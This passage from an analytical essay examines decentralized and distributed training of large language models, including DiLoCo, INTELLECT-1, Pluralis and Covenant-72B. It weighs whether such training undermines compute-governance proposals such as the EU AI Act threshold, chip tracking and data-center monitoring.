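Ordinary DiLoCo also sends all its data in one burst, and every site waits for the slowest. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. That lowers the peak bandwidth needed, but the sites still have to stay synchronized. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed this requirement. Each site sends fragments to a central program, which waits for a minimum number of sites, allows a short grace period for others, and then updates the shared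 model without the rest.

They tested this with simulated failures on a model of 5 billion parameters. They assumed 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or about one failure every 26 seconds across the system. With eight sites, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that could shrink and regrow around failures. Average scores on text benchmarks were 69.8 and 69.7, respectively.

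Douillard and colleagues also mixed two generations of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in one run. The slowest sites were 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added random variation on top of that. When every site had to wait for the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Waiting for only one site raised this to 100%, but average text scores fell from 54.4 to 51.4 and image scores from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace period raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0 with no loss of working time. This is good evidence that DiLoCo can tolerate moderate differences in speed. But the gap between a T4 and a 3090 is far larger, and the tests used clusters inside Google and models of at most 9 billion parameters.

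### Complete training runs

Several groups have since trained language models over the internet on far more data than Yuan and colleagues used. The following three took different approaches:

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Hardware | What each participant held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 servers with eight H100s each | Whole model |
| Pluralis | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | More than 1,700 consumer GPUs over the run | One stage |
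| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 contributors at a time, with at least eight B200s each | Whole model |

INTELLECT-1, from 2024, used DiLoCo and 8-bit compression. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that INTELLECT-1's servers trained for about 38 minutes between synchronizations, which took 8.3 minutes each, so they were computing about 82% of the time. Only approved participants could join.

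Lidin and colleagues' own run was open to anyone with suitable hardware, and they describe it as the largest of its kind so far. It used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo with much heavier compression. After every 30 steps, each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 parameter changes, rounded to two bits each, which made the messages 146 times smaller. Each participant also kept a record of what it had left out and added most of that to the next round. A round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time.

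The network's speed is less clear. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. But at their compression settings, each participant would have to upload about 2 GB per round, which would take more than two minutes at that speed. Downloading the contributions of 19 others would take about ten minutes. The 70 seconds would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times higher. The download speed would then be 4 gigabits per second, about the same as that of the link between Yuan and colleagues' two FluidStack sites.

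Since participants could be careless or dishonest, a validator program tested whether their updates improved the model on small samples of data. To catch people who copied others' work, it also checked whether each update helped more on the participant's assigned data than on other data. At most 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Turnover still affected training. Participation was lower than planned, so Lidin and colleagues had to extend the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

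On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 32.7% for INTELLECT-1. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6% to 84.3%). The models used different data and training methods, so these scores can't isolate the effect of decentralized training, but they show that a model trained over the internet can match a centrally trained model of similar size from 2023.

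But the INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B training runs avoided the problem that the 2022 scheduler was meant to solve. Every participant had a server that could train the whole model, so activations never had to cross a slow link. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training Covenant-72B takes about 1.15 terabytes of memory, not counting activations, which helps explain why each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

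The Pluralis run is closer to what Yuan and colleagues envisioned. It split the model into stages on scattered consumer GPUs, and many of its 303 participants had connections slower than 100 megabits per second. At that speed, sending the activations for a single sequence from one stage to the next would take about five seconds. Pluralis cut this to 0.05 seconds by changing the model's architecture so that activations could be compressed without loss by a factor of about 100. It also compressed gradients by a factor of 64.

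Snewin reports that the model's error followed that of a centralized baseline throughout the three-week run. But the model was trained on only about five tokens per parameter, compared with 15 for Covenant-72B and 100 for INTELLECT-1, so the run was more a test of the system than an attempt at a competitive model. Failures were constant, and some GPUs averaged their gradients with only 10% of their peers, which left copies of the same stage with different parameters. Repeating every failed exchange would have taken too long, so Pluralis let training continue and averaged a small part of the parameters every five steps to bring the copies closer together.

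## Does it weaken the assumption that large training runs need large clusters?

It does, but only slightly. Yuan and colleagues showed that GPUs connected by slow links could train a model together with a tolerable loss of speed, but on a far smaller scale than the training runs that concern regulators. The assumption matters for compute governance, which means regulating AI development through control over computing hardware or knowledge of who has it. Many compute governance proposals rely on large training runs taking place in large, visible clusters of chips.

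### The argument for regulating compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the case for this approach in detail. The part that concerns clusters has four steps:

1. The most capable models take a very large amount of computing to train.
2. Training is efficient only when the chips are close together and have fast connections.
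3. A large concentration of chips is easy to see.
4. Regulators can therefore find the developers of the most capable models and check what they are doing.

Strong evidence shows that large training runs need a lot of computing. Sastry and colleagues report that the amount used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. Chips improved much more slowly, so developers had to buy more of them. Large clusters are also hard to hide. One with 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and a large data center can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. In 2023, the world had only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts.

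Finding a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are computing. The owner would have to report that, which raises privacy concerns. Most data centers also do work unrelated to AI.

Yuan and colleagues' results bear on whether a large training run needs its GPUs in one place. If scattered GPUs can train a model efficiently, a large run no longer requires a large cluster, and regulators might not notice it. The run would still need just as much computing, because the scheduler doesn't change the number of calculations.

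Sastry and colleagues also give reasons for regulating chips that apply wherever the chips are. Governments can count chips and keep them from particular buyers, and only a few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and NVIDIA has over 90% of the market for data-center GPU designs. Scattered training would make chips harder to find after they are sold, but they would still come from the same few suppliers.

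### How the paper entered the debate

Sastry and colleagues write that their proposal, compute governance, works better when anyone who wants a lot of computing has to use a large data center. One limit they discuss, citing the 2022 paper, is that developers could instead split a training run among several smaller data centers, which would be harder to identify. In early 2024 they considered this a future risk. They called training on huge numbers of scattered gaming GPUs technically infeasible at the time, and expected that decentralized training of capable models would still take enormous resources.

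The paper's scheduler doesn't reduce traffic, so DiLoCo and the later compression methods are better examples of progress in communication-efficient training, although the paper has been presented as one.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that data-center chips should record traces of the models they train, so that inspectors can check whether a developer has broken agreed rules. The plan would fail if developers could train large models without such chips. In an appendix, Shavit cites Yuan and colleagues, along with the SWARM paper, as evidence that large-scale training on consumer chips may be possible, though with "substantial cost and speed penalties".

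Yuan and colleagues tested only data-center GPUs, the V100 and the A40, but it is reasonable to infer that consumer chips would work too. According to Shavit, the two types differ mainly in how fast they exchange data with other chips, with 900 gigabytes per second for an H100 and 64 for NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card. No link in the worldwide test came close to either speed, so the V100s got no benefit from their faster networking.

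If consumer chips did become good enough for large training runs, Shavit suggests searching for data centers directly, regulating the high-capacity switches that connect chips, or adding monitoring to consumer chips. Training over ordinary internet connections doesn't need those switches, so regulating them would do little to limit it.

Yuan and colleagues hoped that cheaper training would help small companies and research groups, and believed that wider access could "shift the balance of power positively". They also warned that it could reduce control over computing resources and accelerate the risks of foundation models. They called for new governance structures but didn't propose any.

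### How far 64 GPUs would get

Laws usually measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. A V100 can do at most 125 trillion of these per second. In a year, 64 of them could do:

> 64 × 125 trillion × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, or 40 times as much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model trained with more computing than that poses systemic risk. The model's developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

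The estimate for the V100s is generous because no training run keeps its chips at peak speed for a year. At the speed Yuan and colleagues measured for their 13-billion-parameter model, the 32 A40s in the test between two real sites would have performed about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

The table compares these figures with actual training runs. The Covenant-72B figure is based on an assumed six operations per parameter per token. The figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is derived from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which in 2025 described that model's training run as the largest to date.

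| | FLOP | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 32 A40s for a year, at measured speed | 4.5 × 10^22 | 1/220 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 1/170 |
| 64 V100s for a year, at peak speed | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1/40 |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1/32 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/21 |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 50 times |

Even at peak speed, the 64 GPUs couldn't have trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, within a year. Better chips would help more than better scheduling, since an H100 is about eight times as fast as a V100, while the scheduler made training at most 2.7 times faster. But 64 H100s running at peak speed for a year would deliver only a fifth of the EU compute threshold.

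A lower threshold would change the result. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data, because such models might help someone design a biological weapon. At peak speed, 64 V100s would pass the lower threshold in about five months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

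### One company with many sites, or many owners

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan argue that policy debates often confuse what they call distributed and decentralized training. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, a community contributes the GPUs and no central organization coordinates them. Their example is INTELLECT-1, though it fits only loosely because its organizers decided who could join. They acknowledge that no training system is fully decentralized yet.

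A regulator can question a company or order it to stop, but if nobody is in charge, there may be no one to hold responsible and no way to shut the system down.

Yuan and colleagues call their system "decentralized", but it is closer to what Kryś and colleagues call distributed training, because whoever runs the scheduler knows which GPUs are taking part and could stop the run. Training on volunteers' machines, which Yuan and colleagues hoped for, would be decentralized, and later systems such as SWARM moved in that direction.

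When a large company spreads a run over several sites, the sites are still large. Epoch AI described a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer fiber-optic network would connect the sites at 6 petabits per second, about six million times the speed of a typical link in the 2022 paper's worldwide test. It would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Even the smallest site would use 300 megawatts, and in 2023 only about 140 data centers could use more than 100 megawatts.

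Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two of Sastry's co-authors, therefore consider the fears overstated. They told Transformer, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train the most advanced models, even across several locations. Governments could follow these companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing. Laying cables between the data centers would also attract attention. This argument is convincing for distributed training by large companies, but it doesn't cover many small owners connected over the ordinary internet, who would need neither large sites nor new cables.

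### Could training over the internet catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs on decentralized networks had used about 1,000 times less computing than those of frontier model developers. It concluded that training over the internet at frontier scale is technically feasible, but these networks are unlikely to gather enough computing power for it this decade.

The claim of feasibility rests on an extrapolation. Starting from INTELLECT-1, Epoch AI estimates that heavier compression would allow 64 times as much computing, and that overlapping more of the communication with training would multiply that by four. The result is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but only about 3% of Grok 4's total. Epoch AI expects further methods to close the gap, but nobody has yet combined them all at scale.

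Training over the internet also takes more computation than centralized training to reach the same quality. Epoch AI cites evidence that going from one site to eight with DiLoCo has the same effect as cutting computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a centralized one.

The largest internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, or around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts that they will, and uses two earlier networks to estimate how far internet training could grow:

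- Folding@home, at its peak speed, could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues caution that its raw speed doesn't carry over directly to AI training, which is a very different kind of work.
- Bitcoin's network consists of about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same amount spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current growth rate could last three to six years. But at the current rate of 20-fold a year, runs would grow by a factor of 50 in about 16 months and by a factor of 5,000 in less than three years. Growth would therefore slow earlier than Epoch AI suggests, which strengthens its view that internet training won't catch up this decade.

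The EU threshold is much easier to reach than the frontier because it stays fixed while frontier runs grow. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the threshold compute, so one more year of 20-fold growth would reach it. Internet-trained models could therefore become subject to the EU's extra duties while still far behind the best models. It might then be unclear who has to carry out those duties.

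The growing use of reinforcement learning adds uncertainty. In this form of training, a model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer rewards the better ones. Kryś and colleagues explain that a model may process text 1,000 times for each update to its parameters, so GPUs need to synchronize much less often. Many participants would only have to generate attempts and send in the results, which takes less memory than full training. The training run for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, used more than 800 machines in this way. However, the run started from an existing model, and later tests suggested that the extra training had made it worse. Transformer reports that scattered training is easy to monitor now because it needs large sites and cables, and that reinforcement learning could remove that need.

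### What this means for regulation

The EU threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model, wherever the chips are. Training over slow links therefore does not exempt a developer, but it could make the duty to report harder to enforce. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Large, visible clusters give regulators some idea of which companies ought to be reporting.

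Other rules refer to the cluster itself. Biden's order also covered data centers above a certain computing speed if their chips were connected at more than 100 Gbps. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that rules based on cluster size can miss training spread across many sites, and that chip tracking and whistleblowing would help.

Ansari warns that if decentralized training continues to scale, regulators could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs. The warning relies largely on Kryś and colleagues, who describe models of about 10 billion parameters trained over the internet and say it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with the frontier. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, regulators seem unlikely to lose that ability this decade, at least for the largest runs.

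Dean Ball has a broader objection to compute thresholds. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written for Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional soon after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, Ball argues that computing gets cheaper so quickly that a fixed threshold soon covers startups and other small developers. But raising the threshold would exempt smaller models that have become just as capable. Eighteen months after GPT-4 came out, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks. Decentralized training makes the problem worse, in Ball's view, because developers could conceal how much computing they use. Ball considers training on millions of home computers unlikely, but notes that nearly everyone in AI research would benefit from progress toward decentralized training.

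Ball's point about efficiency is stronger than the one about scattered training because it doesn't depend on unproven technology. Sastry and colleagues accept that any given ability becomes cheaper to train each year, but they reply that the most capable models at any given time will still take the most computing, so regulators can keep watching the few companies that build them. But if a model becomes dangerous once it reaches a fixed level of ability, regulators will eventually lose track of who can build one, even if all training stays in large data centers.

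Kryś and colleagues expect controls on chip exports to remain useful, because training with less communication doesn't take less computing and often takes more. Yuan and colleagues' worldwide system was slower than data-center training on the same number of GPUs, so a developer would need more GPUs or more time to finish the same run. A chip shortage would therefore hurt scattered training at least as much as data-center training.

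Shavit's inspection plan also works across several data centers, as long as they all use monitored chips. If a fraction *f* of a developer's chips took part in a forbidden run and each one holds a trace of it, an inspector who checks *s* chips at random will find at least one trace with this probability:

> 1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*

If 1% of the chips took part, checking 230 chips gives a 90% chance of finding a trace. The formula doesn't depend on where the chips are, but the inspector needs a complete register of them. The chips also need security features that many already sold don't have. Ansari judges that the methods for proving what a chip has trained still need research and development.

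Consumer GPUs are the hardest case for any plan that relies on tracking chips. Data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, according to Sastry and colleagues. They want regulation to leave consumer hardware alone as far as possible, and Shavit also rejects policing personal computers, on ethical grounds. So far, consumer GPUs have trained only small models over the internet. The Pluralis run took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/6,000 of the EU threshold.
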